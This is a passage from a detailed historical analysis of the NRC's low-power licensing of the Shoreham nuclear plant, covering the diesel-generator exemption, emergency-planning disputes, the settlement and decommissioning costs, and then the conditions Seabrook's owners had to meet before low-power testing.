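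The board's judgment was sensible engineering, but it weakened the Commission's test. Compared directly at five percent power, the substitutes were much slower and somewhat less robust. The board could call the two systems equally safe only because a core at low power can wait half an hour for cooling. Low power was again making up for weaker equipment, although CLI-84-8 had seemed to remove that advantage from the comparison.

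The board found that the gas turbine, which stood in a switchyard 300 feet south of the reactor building, could supply the plant within about ten minutes. The mobile diesels were the backup, and either the turbine or a single diesel could power the emergency cooling. Based on the record of a similar unit, the turbine would start 97.6 percent of the time. Each diesel had started 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 99 percent for qualified emergency generators across the industry.

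If the four diesels failed independently, all of them would fail to start only once in about 26 million attempts. Suffolk County's engineers pointed out that they were not independent, because one fuel line fed all four. The board called this irrelevant, since the turbine would still be available if the diesels failed. It thought the only weak point the turbine and diesels shared was a concrete block wall, where their cables entered the same room about 40 feet apart. LILCO had agreed to provide a separate route for the diesels' power.

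The board was too confident about that. After its decision, the staff found another fault that could have disabled both the turbine and the diesels. LILCO and the staff agreed on a remedy, and the county appeared to accept that it worked. A full hearing had missed this fault in equipment that LILCO had put together for a temporary purpose, though that does not show the substitute system was unsafe.

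The county also argued that an earthquake could knock out the turbine, the diesels and the grid together. The board replied that the NRC did not require companies to assume an earthquake would also break a major pipe, because the pipes could withstand one. If no pipe broke, pumps driven by the reactor's steam could keep the core covered, and LILCO would have at least 30 days to restore power. LILCO had promised to shut the reactor down if forecasters issued a hurricane warning or a tornado watch for the area, or if instruments on the site detected slight ground movement. The board made these promises conditions of the license.

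### The finished plant and the capital markets

The board then weighed the six equities and found that all favored LILCO. Shoreham was complete, and the company could start loading fuel within two or three weeks of getting a license. The application had taken more than 180 hearing days over eight years, before seven licensing boards. More than 310 witnesses had testified, and LILCO put its legal costs at over $33 million. The board blamed much of this on the county's "unremitting and often bitter opposition". It acknowledged that the NRC's rules allowed the county to litigate as it had, but said this was beside the point.

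The board relied on Anthony Nozzolillo, who managed LILCO's financial analysis, for evidence about the company's finances. LILCO was having difficulty borrowing, and Nozzolillo testified that an exemption would send "a positive signal to the capital markets" and help it raise cash. The board found this reasonable and credible. It also accepted that finishing the tests three months sooner could put the plant into commercial service that much sooner, which would save about $50 million in oil.

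Starting the tests three months earlier would save oil only if LILCO received a full-power license as soon as it was ready for one. That was unlikely, because the dispute over emergency planning would probably outlast the tests. The board considered the licensing timetable when it rejected another of the company's claims, a tax benefit of $45 million, on the ground that nobody could reasonably expect full-power operation before the end of 1984. But it did not consider the timetable when it assessed the oil saving.

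The board had a stronger argument on inconsistency. The NRC had licensed two other reactors whose Delaval diesels had similar unresolved problems, Catawba in South Carolina for low power and Grand Gulf in Mississippi for full power. On good faith, the county's lawyers had tried to show that LILCO could have dealt with its engines sooner. The board answered that the Commission had asked for an honest effort, not a perfect one, and cited the repairs to the Delaval engines and the purchase of the Colt ones.

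### The Commission's ruling

Under CLI-84-8, the exemption could not take effect until the commissioners reviewed it, and on February 8, 1985, they heard the parties again. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Oral Hearing on Shoreham* (1985), Fabian Palomino, special counsel to Governor Cuomo, warned that contaminating the plant would leave New York with more than $150 million of economic waste. Herbert Brown, representing Suffolk County, said the low-power tests were not delaying the plant. He said LILCO had told the licensing board the tests would take only 25 or 30 days, and the company could easily complete them while it worked on emergency planning, if it ever resolved that issue.

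Brown also reminded the commissioners that in May 1984 LILCO's lawyer had told them any license would greatly raise its bankers' confidence. He called the request a plea for a "signal to Wall Street" and said Congress had not created the NRC to worry about a power company's bankers. He argued that the county's case did not depend on safety, because LILCO would still have to show exigent circumstances even if the substitute generators were as safe as qualified ones. He also said LILCO had caused its own trouble by buying engines that broke.

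Four days later the Commission voted four to one to let the exemption take effect. In CLI-85-01 the Commission accepted the board's reading of "as safe as" and said that full compliance had little safety significance at such low power. It also counted several other things in LILCO's favor: the value of finding problems early, the unusual length and cost of the case, the late appearance of the diesel issue, the company's recent efforts to comply, and the uncertainty about how the NRC would treat exemptions.

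The majority gave no weight to the cost of wasted fuel or to any "favorable signal" to the financial markets. It accepted for the sake of argument the county's claims that New York might not need Shoreham's electricity for ten years and that LILCO's own negligence might have created the need for an exemption, but it thought the balance would still favor the company. It also rejected the argument that state and county officials should make the final decision about the public interest, because Congress had given the NRC the job of regulating nuclear safety.

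Asselstine dissented. LILCO had stressed the benefit of getting a five percent license three months before the ruling on its diesels, but he thought this benefit was slight because a boiling water reactor could do little at five percent power that it could not do cold. He thought the gains LILCO described would come only from full-power operation, which might be far off or never happen. He also did not think that a long case or a finished building justified waiving a safety rule. The remaining argument was LILCO's finances, and he wrote that the Commission "should not be in the business of relaxing its licensing requirements" because a company was short of money.

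He probably understated what the tests could do. LILCO's program for Phases III and IV included measuring hot pipes and running pumps on the reactor's steam, tests it did not plan to attempt with a cold reactor. But those tests would be just as useful three months later, and he was right that LILCO had not given a strong reason to do them immediately.

The other four commissioners attached a short reply. They pointed out that their order had expressly given the signal no weight, and complained that Asselstine was again questioning the motives of colleagues who disagreed with him. They thought this distracted the public from the important issues in the case.

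Nothing in the order contradicts the majority's account of its reasons. But the majority had set the financial arguments aside "to simplify the limited review", without saying that they were improper. The Commission's own list in CLI-84-8 had invited the board to consider financial hardship, and the board had accepted the signal to investors as part of it. Asselstine's objection therefore applied to the Commission's test as well as to the way the majority used it. Without the financial arguments, most of the remaining considerations were reasons to be lenient with LILCO after a long and awkward case, and only the early discovery of problems was a benefit of running the tests.

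### The appeal board and the final license

The permission for Phases III and IV lasted nine days, until the appeal board reversed part of the licensing board's ruling over a security issue in ALAB-800 on February 21, 1985. NRC rules required special protection for "vital" equipment, meaning anything whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation, or that would be needed to protect the public afterward. In August 1984, New York and Suffolk County had tried to argue that the substitute generators needed this protection against sabotage. The licensing board had refused to hear the argument because it thought that treating the generators as vital would defeat the purpose of the exemption.

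The appeal board disagreed. According to LILCO's (1985) petition asking the Commission to overturn the decision, the board relied on the findings that had won LILCO the exemption. It reasoned that if the plant had 55 minutes to restore power after a major pipe break, and the company was relying on the turbine and mobile diesels to do it, those machines were vital. The board sent the security questions back for further hearings and canceled the authorization for the last two phases. It left in place the finding that the balance of equities favored LILCO.

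This argument is persuasive, because the licensing board had let the generators replace an onsite power supply without requiring LILCO to guard them as one. LILCO answered that the generators' security would matter only if four unlikely events coincided: a major pipe break, the loss of the grid, a failure to restore power in time, and an attempt at sabotage. It had also agreed in October 1984 to give the mobile diesels extra protection. The company said that the delay was costing it between $300,000 and $800,000 a month, that it might lose trained staff, and that it faced another four months' delay if it could not resume testing by the end of June.

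The NRC staff disagreed, replying in March that LILCO had carried out Phases I and II at its own risk, knowing that later licenses might not follow. The Commission had said so when it approved those phases. The staff also thought that issuing the license for Phases III and IV while an appeal was pending would make the appeal pointless.

On June 14, 1985, the board hearing the case against Shoreham's original Delaval diesels ruled for LILCO and authorized operation at up to five percent of rated power. Because LILCO could now rely on the repaired engines, it no longer needed the exemption that the parties had fought over for a year.

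Suffolk County (1985) appealed and on June 18 asked the appeal board to delay the license. It argued that the engines were too small to allow for operator mistakes, and that the licensing board had wrongly excluded its evidence on this point. It also feared that LILCO might finish the tests before any court could rule, leaving the plant contaminated whatever the judges decided. The county said the staff planned to give the appeal board only three hours' notice before issuing the license. It also said a delay would not hurt LILCO, because the company still had to win its case on emergency planning before it could run the plant at full power.

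The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the license on July 3, 1985, almost 25 months after LILCO first applied, and informed Congress two days later (NRC, 1985). The license allowed LILCO to raise Shoreham's power from 0.001 percent to five percent.

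## Why did Shoreham never run commercially, and what did it cost to undo the tests?

LILCO started the reactor four days after the NRC issued the license. It tested Shoreham from July 7 to October 8, 1985, and again in August 1986, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards* (1992) describes intermittent low-power operation until a final shutdown in June 1987. By then the core had released about as much energy as it would in two days at full power, or 40 days at five percent power. That is a little under 50 megawatt-days per ton of fuel, or about a third of one percent of the fuel's design energy.

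In 1987 Ronnie Lo, the NRC's project manager for Shoreham, swore in an affidavit that LILCO had completed all its operator training and all the scheduled tests it could do at low power. The affidavit is in the NRC's file on Gibson's (1988) *Freedom of Information Act Request 88-63*, which came from the county's law firm. According to Lo, LILCO connected the main generator to the grid in August 1986 and briefly supplied a little electricity, although the two engineers advising the county had expected too little steam to turn the turbine. Lo knew of no fault in the plant or its staff that would prevent operation at 25 percent power, but did not list any problems the tests had revealed. The affidavit therefore does not show whether the tests led to much early discovery of problems, the benefit the commissioners had counted on in 1985.

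Completing the tests also ended the lawsuit over them. Suffolk County and Governor Cuomo were still asking a federal appeals court to cancel the low-power orders because the NRC had not studied the environmental effects of testing a plant that might never get a full-power license. On March 12, 1987, the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding who was right. The core and its cooling water were already radioactive, and lawyers for both sides conceded that the effects of more testing would range from "minor" to "virtually zero". LILCO had finished the tests before any court could rule, as the county had feared in June 1985.

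### Suffolk County's refusal

The county had once supported the plant. At a construction hearing in 1970, its chief executive urged the federal board to license Shoreham immediately, and in September 1981 the county signed a contract to write the emergency plan that the NRC's new rule required. It repudiated the contract in February 1982 and paid consultants $600,000 for a draft of its own. In February 1983, after public hearings, county executive Peter Cohalan declared that Long Island's "unique local conditions" made it impossible to protect people in a serious accident. The county legislature then resolved to end planning and never to adopt or carry out a plan for Shoreham. It reasoned that a plan would mislead residents into thinking they were protected.

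This history comes from LILCO (1983), a brief opposing the county's motion to end the licensing case. LILCO had an interest in making the county look fickle, but the brief quotes the resolution at length, and the dates of the contract and the change of course are easy to check. LILCO also pointed out that the county's own consultants had never called emergency planning impossible.

The county argued that the NRC could not license a plant unless the local government took part in planning. LILCO answered that the rule referred to "local plans", not plans by local governments, and asked for a chance to prove that its own plan would work. It warned that the county's reading would give every county near a reactor a veto, even over plants already running, and that the decision could change with each election. This was a strong objection to a formal veto, but LILCO still had no legal authority to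 carry out its own plan, as the New York court ruled in 1985. LILCO also suggested that the county might change its mind again, but the county never did.

### The drill

The NRC could not issue a full-power license until the emergency plan had been tested in an exercise. LILCO's plan depended on the Local Emergency Response Organization, made up mostly of company employees. FEMA scheduled an exercise for February 13, 1986. Neither the state nor the county would take part, so federal employees were to play their officials.

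The county responded with Local Law 2-86, which took effect on January 16. The law made it a crime to take part in an emergency drill that simulated county officials if the county legislature disapproved of the drill. Gregory Blass, who led the legislature, asked FEMA how it could justify testing an unlawful plan for a plant that could not operate.

Federal lawyers also faced a political difficulty. In October 1984, President Reagan had assured a Long Island congressman that his administration did not favor imposing federal authority over state and local objections to an evacuation plan. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, argued that this promise did not rule out a lawsuit (Roberts 1986, in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a file of White House papers). He wrote that the county was resisting any plan at all, rather than raising specific objections that federal officials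 then overrode. The county could have replied that its specific objection was that no plan would work.

On February 10 a federal judge barred the county from enforcing the law. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986), he held that Congress had left the testing of such plans to the federal government. He saw the law as another attempt by the county to stop a plant it considered unsafe, though the county had described it as a defense of its police powers. He distinguished the law from a California moratorium on new reactors, which the Supreme Court had upheld because the state had a reason other than safety and had acted before construction.

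The exercise went ahead three days later. The NRC's lawyers had told the county that the stand-ins would make no decisions, take no command and perform no official functions. They were there so FEMA could see whether LILCO's organization could accommodate real officials, supply them with resources and keep them informed. The exercise tested LILCO's part of a joint response, but it could not show how county police or the governor's staff would act under a plan they had never practiced.

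FEMA found four deficiencies in the company's half, and in 1988, nearly two years after the exercise, a licensing board concluded that they revealed "fundamental flaws" in the plan. LILCO repeated the exercise on June 7–9, 1988. According to LILCO (1988), FEMA found no deficiencies that time and judged that the plan gave reasonable assurance of protecting the public.

### The request for 25 percent power

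On April 14, 1987, while the dispute over the first exercise continued, LILCO asked the Commission for permission to run Shoreham at 25 percent of rated power, saying that Long Island needed the electricity that summer. The exception for offsite plans covered operation only up to 5 percent, so LILCO relied on all three grounds in the 1980 rule for excusing deficiencies in a plan.

The company argued that accidents at a quarter of full power would be slower and so much smaller that emergency planning was unwarranted more than a mile from the plant, though it did not ask to drop the ten-mile zone. The compelling reasons it gave for operating included the need for power and Long Island's dependence on foreign oil, and it later added national security.

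All five commissioners voted to reject the request on June 11. They cited a lack of time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Plant Told Not to Increase Power*. Chairman Lando Zech said the NRC's procedures would not allow it to finish the case before the end of the summer. The Commission did not rule on the safety argument, and it let LILCO file again with the licensing board.

LILCO did so on July 14 and asked for a new board and a faster schedule that skipped the usual stage in which opponents set out their contentions. The staff opposed the shortcut, noting that LILCO's accident analyses were new and had not been tested in a hearing (NRC, 1987). The staff also doubted whether the drafters of the clause had meant it to cover a company that made its planning gaps less significant by promising to run at lower power. In January 1988 the board allowed the request to proceed but gave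 the state and county a right to be heard on relevant issues. The state and county sought permission to appeal that order in *Governments' Motion for Leave to File Interlocutory Appeal* (Suffolk County, 1988).

The staff's technical review, finished in October 1988, supported much of LILCO's case. At 25 percent power, the core would hold about a quarter of the fission products it would hold at full power, and the distance at which someone could receive a dose large enough to cause injury would shrink to about a third. Accidents would also unfold more slowly. In about 80 percent of the core-melt accidents studied, at least 12 hours would pass before a release, and in another 17 percent, six to 12 hours. The remaining three percent, nearly all caused by extreme earthquakes, would still release radiation in about an hour. At full power, about three-quarters of releases would come two to six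 hours after the accident began.

LILCO argued that even an improvised evacuation would usually succeed in this time. It estimated that people could clear the ten-mile zone in six and a half hours in normal summer weather with nobody directing traffic. That leaves a wide margin for the slow accidents but little or none for those at the fast end of the six-to-12-hour group, especially if officials took an hour or two to decide. The NRC staff put the chance of a core melt at about half the full-power figure, which was a smaller reduction than the one in consequences and smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation of the Request to Operate the Shoreham Nuclear Power Station*, vibration from running for long periods at reduced flow could wear out pumps and valves, and the staff wanted LILCO to inspect certain valves every two years.

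LILCO never won approval for its 25 percent power request, and the full-power license later made it unnecessary. If the Commission had granted the request in 1987, one month at 25 percent power would have burned almost four times as much fuel as all of Shoreham's tests combined.

### The 1987 rule on utility plans

In the fall of 1987 the NRC changed the rule that had held up the full-power license. A company could now qualify with a utility plan if it had failed to meet the planning standards mainly because governments refused to take part, and if it had made a sustained, good-faith effort to get their cooperation. The NRC would assume in judging such a plan that state and local officials would do their best to protect the public in a real emergency and would generally follow the company's plan. A government could rebut the assumption, for instance by offering a timely, workable plan of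 its own that it would use. A 1986 Commission ruling on Shoreham had similarly let the staff assume that governments would improvise a response.

The best argument for the rule is that its assumption is almost certainly true, since a governor or county police chief would act if a radioactive cloud approached a town. LILCO added that improvised evacuations happen often in the United States, generally with good results. Under the old rule, a government that wanted to stop a plant had a reason to leave its residents unprepared, and the new rule removed that reason. Congress had also given the job of judging nuclear safety to the NRC, not the counties.

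An emergency plan requires more than willingness to respond. The 1980 rule had required training, exercises and assigned duties because improvisation had gone badly at Three Mile Island. An official who means well but has never seen the plan may still send buses to the wrong school. The 1986 exercise could not fill this gap because its stand-ins were not allowed to decide anything. There was also disagreement about who should judge the plan. Elected officials had held hearings and concluded that evacuation would not work, yet the new rule let the NRC count on their help to carry out a plan they had rejected. On balance, the new rule was a reasonable answer to a veto, but it lowered the Commission's 1980 standard by letting the NRC treat expected good intentions as part of the preparation.

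In September 1988 the licensing board found that LILCO's emergency plan, together with the "best efforts" of the state and county, was good enough. It also dismissed the state and county from the case for what it called a "sustained and willful strategy of disobedience and disrespect", which included refusing to provide information about their emergency resources. With no opponents left, the board authorized a full-power license. The appeal board reversed that two weeks later because a different licensing board was handling the emergency exercise, and the first board could not dismiss anyone from the second board's case. LILCO went back to asking for permission to run at 25 percent power.

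### The settlement and the unused license

By then LILCO had agreed in principle to give the plant up. After the 1987 rule made a license more likely, Governor Cuomo stepped up his efforts to close Shoreham by other means. In March 1988 the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which the state had created, tried to buy all of LILCO. The bid failed, but the two sides kept talking and reached a tentative agreement on May 26, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant*. New York would buy the plant for one dollar and take it apart. In return LILCO could raise its rates by five percent a year for at least three years, and perhaps for seven more. LILCO also agreed not to run the plant above the test level, even if the NRC granted a full-power license in the meantime.

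Opponents attacked this agreement as too expensive for customers, according to News 12, a Long Island television station. The parties signed a revised version on February 28, 1989, which kept the one-dollar price and the promise not to run the plant. LILCO nevertheless kept pursuing its license, as its spokesman had said in 1988 it would until the final papers were signed. That was a sensible precaution, because the settlement still needed approval from shareholders and others, and the company would want a plant it could run if the settlement collapsed.

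The Commission voted four to zero for a full-power license on April 20, 1989, and the license followed the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, Shoreham was the first American reactor to get one based on a utility's emergency plan. Judge Williams, writing later for a federal appeals court, described the plant as "all dressed up with no place to go".

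The NRC's 1992 evaluation gives most of the dates that followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28, 1989 | LILCO and New York State sign the settlement with LIPA |
| April 21, 1989 | The NRC issues the full-power license |
| June 28, 1989 | The settlement becomes final |
| August 1989 | Workers finish removing fuel from the reactor |
| March 29, 1990 | The NRC forbids LILCO to reload fuel without approval |
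| July 19, 1991 | The NRC reduces the license to one for possession only |
| February 29, 1992 | LIPA takes over the license |
| June 11, 1992 | The NRC authorizes dismantling |

The license allowed LILCO to run Shoreham but did not guarantee a profit. New York's Public Service Commission set the rates the company could charge, and in September 1987 it had refused an increase. A spokesman for the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry lobbying group, took this to mean that LILCO would get no increase if the plant opened. The company was close to bankruptcy, had $2 billion of debt that it wanted to refinance more cheaply, and faced an $8.7 billion lawsuit from Suffolk County and homeowners. The settlement, which former LILCO vice president Matthew Cordaro later called "the deal you couldn't refuse", gave the company higher rates and a large tax write-off.

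Hoping to keep the plant available, the local school district asked the NRC in July 1989 to stop the removal of fuel, according to Murley's *Director's Decision Under 10 C.F.R. § 2.206*. The district and Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy later argued that the NRC had to study resumed operation as an alternative to decommissioning. Long Island Power Authority (1990) replied that the owner and the state had decided to close Shoreham and that the NRC had no say in it. The Commission declined in 1990 to review resumed operation. Meanwhile, LILCO preserved the equipment needed for full power under a program that NRC staff checked, so the plant could still have been returned to service for a while after the settlement.

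### Dismantling a reactor used for two days

During the tests, neutrons from the core had made some of the surrounding steel radioactive, producing isotopes such as iron-55 and cobalt-60 within the metal, where washing the surface could not remove them. Contaminated water had also passed through pipes, pumps and tanks. Most of the main buildings were barely affected, with dose rates below 0.1 millirem an hour. But the NRC expected unshielded rates inside the reactor vessel to range from 0.1 to 100 roentgens an hour. At 100 roentgens an hour, a worker would pass today's annual limit of 5 rem in about three minutes.

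LIPA chose to dismantle the plant immediately. Other owners sometimes wait decades for the radioactivity to fall, but Shoreham's low levels made early work practical, and LIPA wanted to reuse the site. It planned to cut up the reactor vessel, partly under water, and to remove about 79,300 cubic feet of solid waste containing roughly 600 curies. About half the volume came from systems that had cooled or cleaned the reactor's water or handled its waste.

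LIPA expected the workers who took the plant apart to receive a combined dose of 190 person-rem, about what 600 Americans receive in a year from natural background radiation. On the usual assumption that each rem raises a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 0.05 percentage points, that dose implies roughly a one-in-ten chance of one extra death among the whole workforce. The tests therefore exposed these workers to a small added risk.

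The fuel was harder to place. In 1992 LIPA hoped that another American plant would store or use it, and planned to send it to Europe for reprocessing if none would. The NRC required LIPA to suspend decommissioning and submit a new plan if the fuel was still on the site after six years. Philadelphia Electric eventually agreed to take it for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, and barges carried it there. The county's engineers had warned in 1985 that testing would wipe out the fuel's resale value. They may have been right about the price, but Limerick did use the fuel, so its energy was not wasted.

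The dismantling ran from June 1992 to August 1994, according to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1995). The NRC raised its surface limits fortyfold for iron-55 and tritium, which emit only weak radiation. This allowed LIPA to leave much of the thick shield wall around the reactor in place. Independent surveyors confirmed LIPA's measurements. In April 1995, six years after issuing the full-power license, the NRC proposed to end it and release the site for any use, and the license ended that year.

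### What the tests added to the bill

When the NRC approved the dismantling, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC OKs Plans to Dismantle Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* reported that it was expected to cost $186 million. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion, which would have been wasted even if it had closed untested. The rate increases in the settlement also had little to do with the tests, because they compensated LILCO for giving up the whole plant. Customers paid most of these costs. Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine, reported in the 1990s that the state had raised LILCO's rates by 31 percent since 1989, to more than twice the national average. Richard Kessel, who led LIPA during the decommissioning, later said that shareholders had paid close to $2 billion and probably should have paid more.

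The tests probably accounted for nearly all of the $186 million, which covered removing radioactive waste and taking the plant apart. LIPA did not intend to demolish the buildings. If LILCO had never started the reactor, it would have owned uncontaminated steel, unused parts it could try to sell, and fresh fuel. The exact share is uncertain because the $186 million was only a forecast and some spending on guards, staff and paperwork would have continued until the fuel left, even without the tests.

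Stopping after the brief chain reactions of February 1985 would also have avoided most of this, because most of the damage came from the tests at one to five percent power that began that July.

The estimate for dismantling did not include the fuel, which had cost LILCO about $65 million. If the fuel lost all its value, the tests added about $250 million to the cost of closing Shoreham, less than five percent of what the plant had cost to build. That is small compared with the main loss, but large for a test program whose results the owner never used. Palomino, the governor's lawyer, had warned the commissioners in 1985 of more than $150 million in waste, and he was about right, even though the full-power decision went in LILCO's favor.

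## What conditions did Seabrook have to meet before low-power testing?

On October 17, 1986, the NRC licensed Seabrook's owners to load fuel but not to start the reactor. They could not start it until they received a low-power license on May 26, 1989, nearly three years after finishing the plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Begins Testing*. Between the two licenses, the Commission imposed several conditions that LILCO had not faced at Shoreham and removed one that an appeal board had required.

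Seabrook's 1986 license allowed less than any license LILCO had received, since even LILCO's first one had covered brief chain reactions. In October 1987 the NRC raised the property insurance that reactor owners had to carry from $620 million to $1.06 billion, and Seabrook's license holder asked to keep the lower amount until it had a low-power license. According to the NRC, the company said that the reactor had never been critical and that its cooling system was not radioactive. The license also required the owners to keep boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the cooling water. The company was treating the first chain reaction, rather than the loading of fuel, as the step that called for more insurance.

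### A plan for the Massachusetts towns

After Chernobyl, Governor Dukakis suspended emergency planning for Seabrook, and in September 1986 Massachusetts refused to submit plans for its part of the ten-mile zone. He argued that the coast's geography and population made a safe evacuation impossible under any conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Adopts Utility's Seabrook Evacuation Plan*.

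Under section 50.47(d), the NRC could issue a low-power license without a finding on offsite plans. But in January 1987 the Commission put Seabrook's license on hold because no plan existed for the six Massachusetts towns. A licensing board authorized testing on March 25, but the Commission kept the hold in place in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Lifts Key License Delay for A-Plant*.

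The Commission had refused to predict the outcome at Shoreham, where LILCO had at least put forward its own plans. At Seabrook it recognized a narrow exception, under which it could delay low-power testing if someone established beyond significant doubt that there were "truly insuperable obstacles" to a license for any substantial power level. To satisfy itself that the exception did not apply to Seabrook, the Commission told the owners to write their own plan for the Massachusetts towns.

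According to the NRC, the owners' emergency plan addressed all sixteen planning standards and included measures to make up for the missing state and local help. On November 25, 1987, the commissioners voted four to one to lift the hold, finding the plan "bona fide and in the realm of the possible". That fall, the NRC had changed its rules to let utility plans count toward a full-power license, but such a plan would have to meet much stricter standards before the reactor could run commercially. Dukakis said that if the NRC was deciding the future of families and communities on this basis, "we are in very, very deep trouble".

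His complaint would have been stronger against a full-power license. The commissioners were only deciding whether to allow tests, so they had added a condition, though a weak one. The owners had to produce a serious plan, but they did not have to show that it would work. To stop the tests, an opponent had to prove that full-power operation was unattainable, which is nearly impossible in a dispute about roads, police and the cooperation of future governors. The requirement delayed the license by about ten months and would probably have stopped only a company that had no plan at all.

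After the vote, NRC chairman Lando Zech thought Seabrook could have its license within weeks or months. Two technical disputes remained before the licensing board, one about inspecting the steam generator tubes and the other about mussels and other sea life building up in the cooling systems. The owners soon faced a dispute over sirens as well.

### The sirens

Under the 1982 exception, companies did not need findings on offsite plans, but the NRC still reviewed how a company would warn the public because it treated warnings as part of the onsite plan. The Massachusetts towns had fought successfully to have Seabrook's sirens removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). On February 3, 1988, an appeal board ruled that the owners had to win the dispute over prompt warning before they could test the reactor.

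The owners asked the Commission to review this ruling on February 18. The commissioners left the request pending and proposed changing the rule itself. In September they voted four to nothing to let companies test at low power without an emergency siren system. The new rule took effect on October 24 and covered cases already in progress. The NRC's *Order* (1988) of October 7 lifted the siren requirement at Seabrook, and in it the Commission said that it saw "no useful purpose" in discussing whether the appeal board had read the old rule correctly.

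The technical case for the change was reasonable. The Shoreham hearings had shown that operators at five percent power would have nearly an hour to restore cooling, and that any release into the surroundings would come even later. Police could warn many people in that time, though probably not everyone in the ten-mile zone.

In 1982 the Commission conceded that new crews, such as those running a plant in its first weeks, were somewhat more likely to make mistakes, but it thought the smaller hazard at low power easily outweighed this. Sirens are one of the few protections a company can build without asking police or governors to carry out a plan, provided towns let it install them.

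The procedure is harder to defend than the result. The Commission removed a condition while Seabrook was failing to meet it, then used the new rule to avoid deciding the appeal. The towns that had won the argument about the sirens therefore got no ruling on whether their reading of the law was correct.

### The bankrupt owner and the cleanup fund

Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which owned 35.6 percent of Seabrook, sought bankruptcy protection in January 1988. Eleven other utilities owned the rest. The NRC normally didn't ask regulated utilities to prove they could afford to run a reactor, but Massachusetts asked it to waive that exemption and make Seabrook's owners show they could pay for low-power operation, and for closing the plant if the NRC refused a full-power license.

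The Commission first dealt with the cost of decommissioning. In the NRC's *Order* (1988), issued on September 22, it reasoned that cleaning up after low-power tests would probably cost substantially more than running them, and that a shortage of money could delay the cleanup and endanger health. Given the "unique and unusual circumstances of this case", it required the owners to give reasonable assurance, before any testing, that the money would be available if the plant never operated at full power. They had 30 days to submit a plan.

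The company had once put this cost at almost nothing. In November 1986 Edward Brown, who ran the project, told a House subcommittee that testing at five percent would leave radioactivity only in the fuel. He distinguished Seabrook from Shoreham, which had a different type of reactor. In Seabrook's pressurized water reactor, water from the core stays in a closed loop and heats separate water to make steam, so it does not normally contaminate the turbine. Brown said that other reactors of the same design, such as Callaway in Missouri, could use the fuel, and that the cost of disposing of it "would probably net close to zero".

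In October 1988 the owners' estimate was $21.1 million. Seacoast Anti-Pollution League (1988) attached Brown's testimony to its objections and argued that even the new figure left out most of the problem:

- The owners planned to ship the fuel to La Hague in France for reprocessing, but did not include the cost of shipping or reprocessing it, and would need federal approval to export it.
- Reactor owners normally pay for federal disposal of spent fuel through a fee of a tenth of a cent on each kilowatt-hour they sell, and a plant that closed after its tests would have sold none.
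- Half of the $21.1 million was to come from the project's bank balance, which at the start of 1988 held only about two months' running costs.
- The other half depended on new payments from the owners. Besides the bankrupt company, one of them had stopped paying in June, a Vermont cooperative was also in default, and a fourth had no operating revenue.
- By the owners' own estimate, canceling the project would cost another $320 million to $390 million apart from any radioactive cleanup, and these bills might arrive at the same time.

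The League wanted to stop the plant, but it took most of these figures from the owners' own filings. Its point about the bank balance was especially good because the owners had described the same money as their cushion against late payments.

On December 21, 1988, in order CLI-88-10, the Commission rejected the $21 million as too small and too insecure. It required $72.1 million in 1988 dollars, either held in a separate account with extra guarantees or backed by a surety, a third party that promises to pay if the owners do not. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Approves Seabrook Tests, Pilgrim Restart* reported that the Commission refused to review the owners' finances more broadly. The Commission later explained that the fund gave Massachusetts the main thing it had asked for without waiving any rule.

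Zech said the license could come as early as January 6, but the owners took until spring to arrange the guarantee. They chose a surety that would pay out over several years. The NRC's staff made them increase it because they had not allowed enough for inflation, then accepted it on May 3, 1989. The same day, the commissioners voted 5–0 against a hearing on New Hampshire's lack of a place to put low-level radioactive waste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Nuclear Plant Moves Step Closer to License*.

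The opponents noticed that the surety would have to pay only if the NRC denied a full-power license. They feared the owners might withdraw their application, in which case the NRC would never deny it. The Commission replied that an applicant with a radioactive reactor had no automatic right to withdraw, and that it could deny an application that the owners stopped pursuing.

That covers withdrawal, but not what had happened at Shoreham, where a month earlier the NRC had granted LILCO a full-power license for a plant it had already agreed to give up. A guarantee that depended on a denial would not have paid for Shoreham's cleanup. Even so, the fund was the most useful condition the Commission imposed at Seabrook, because the owners had to arrange the money while the reactor was still uncontaminated, when they had the strongest reason to find it.

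### Forty-five minutes at full power

CLI-88-10 also limited how much the owners could run the reactor. The license the NRC issued on May 26, 1989 (Varga 1989, *Issuance of Facility Operating License NPF-67*) limited the reactor to five percent of rated power, or about 170 thermal megawatts, and to a total of 0.75 effective full-power hours. The usual power limit restricts a reactor's output at any moment. The limit on hours also restricted total fuel use, however long the tests lasted.

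Seabrook's rated power was 3,411 thermal megawatts. The NRC's project manager set out the arithmetic in a letter to the company, Nerses (1989), in *Seabrook Low Power Physics Tests*:

0.75 hours × 3,411 MW = 2,558 megawatt-hours

At five percent of rated power, or 170.6 megawatts, the reactor would use up this allowance in 15 hours. The owners expected to spend about ten days on the tests, but they planned to run most of them at very low power, where the allowance would last much longer. The last column of the table is calculated from the cap.

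| Power level | Heat | Planned work | Time to use up the whole allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.01 percent | 0.34 MW | Most of the physics tests | 7,500 hours |
| About 1 percent | 34 MW | Mapping the neutrons across the core | 75 hours |
| About 3 percent | 102 MW | Testing whether water circulates through the core without pumps | 25 hours |
| 5 percent | 171 MW | None; the license limit | 15 hours |

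Measuring such a small amount of energy was difficult. At full power the water gets nearly 60 degrees Fahrenheit hotter as it passes through the core, but at three percent power it gets less than 2 degrees hotter. At most of the planned power levels the rise would be too small to detect. The operators planned to raise the power to about three percent early in the tests, calculate the power from the temperature rise, and record the electric current in two neutron detectors at that level. They could then estimate the power from the current alone. Every five minutes a computer program would read the detectors and add the energy released since the last reading to a running total.

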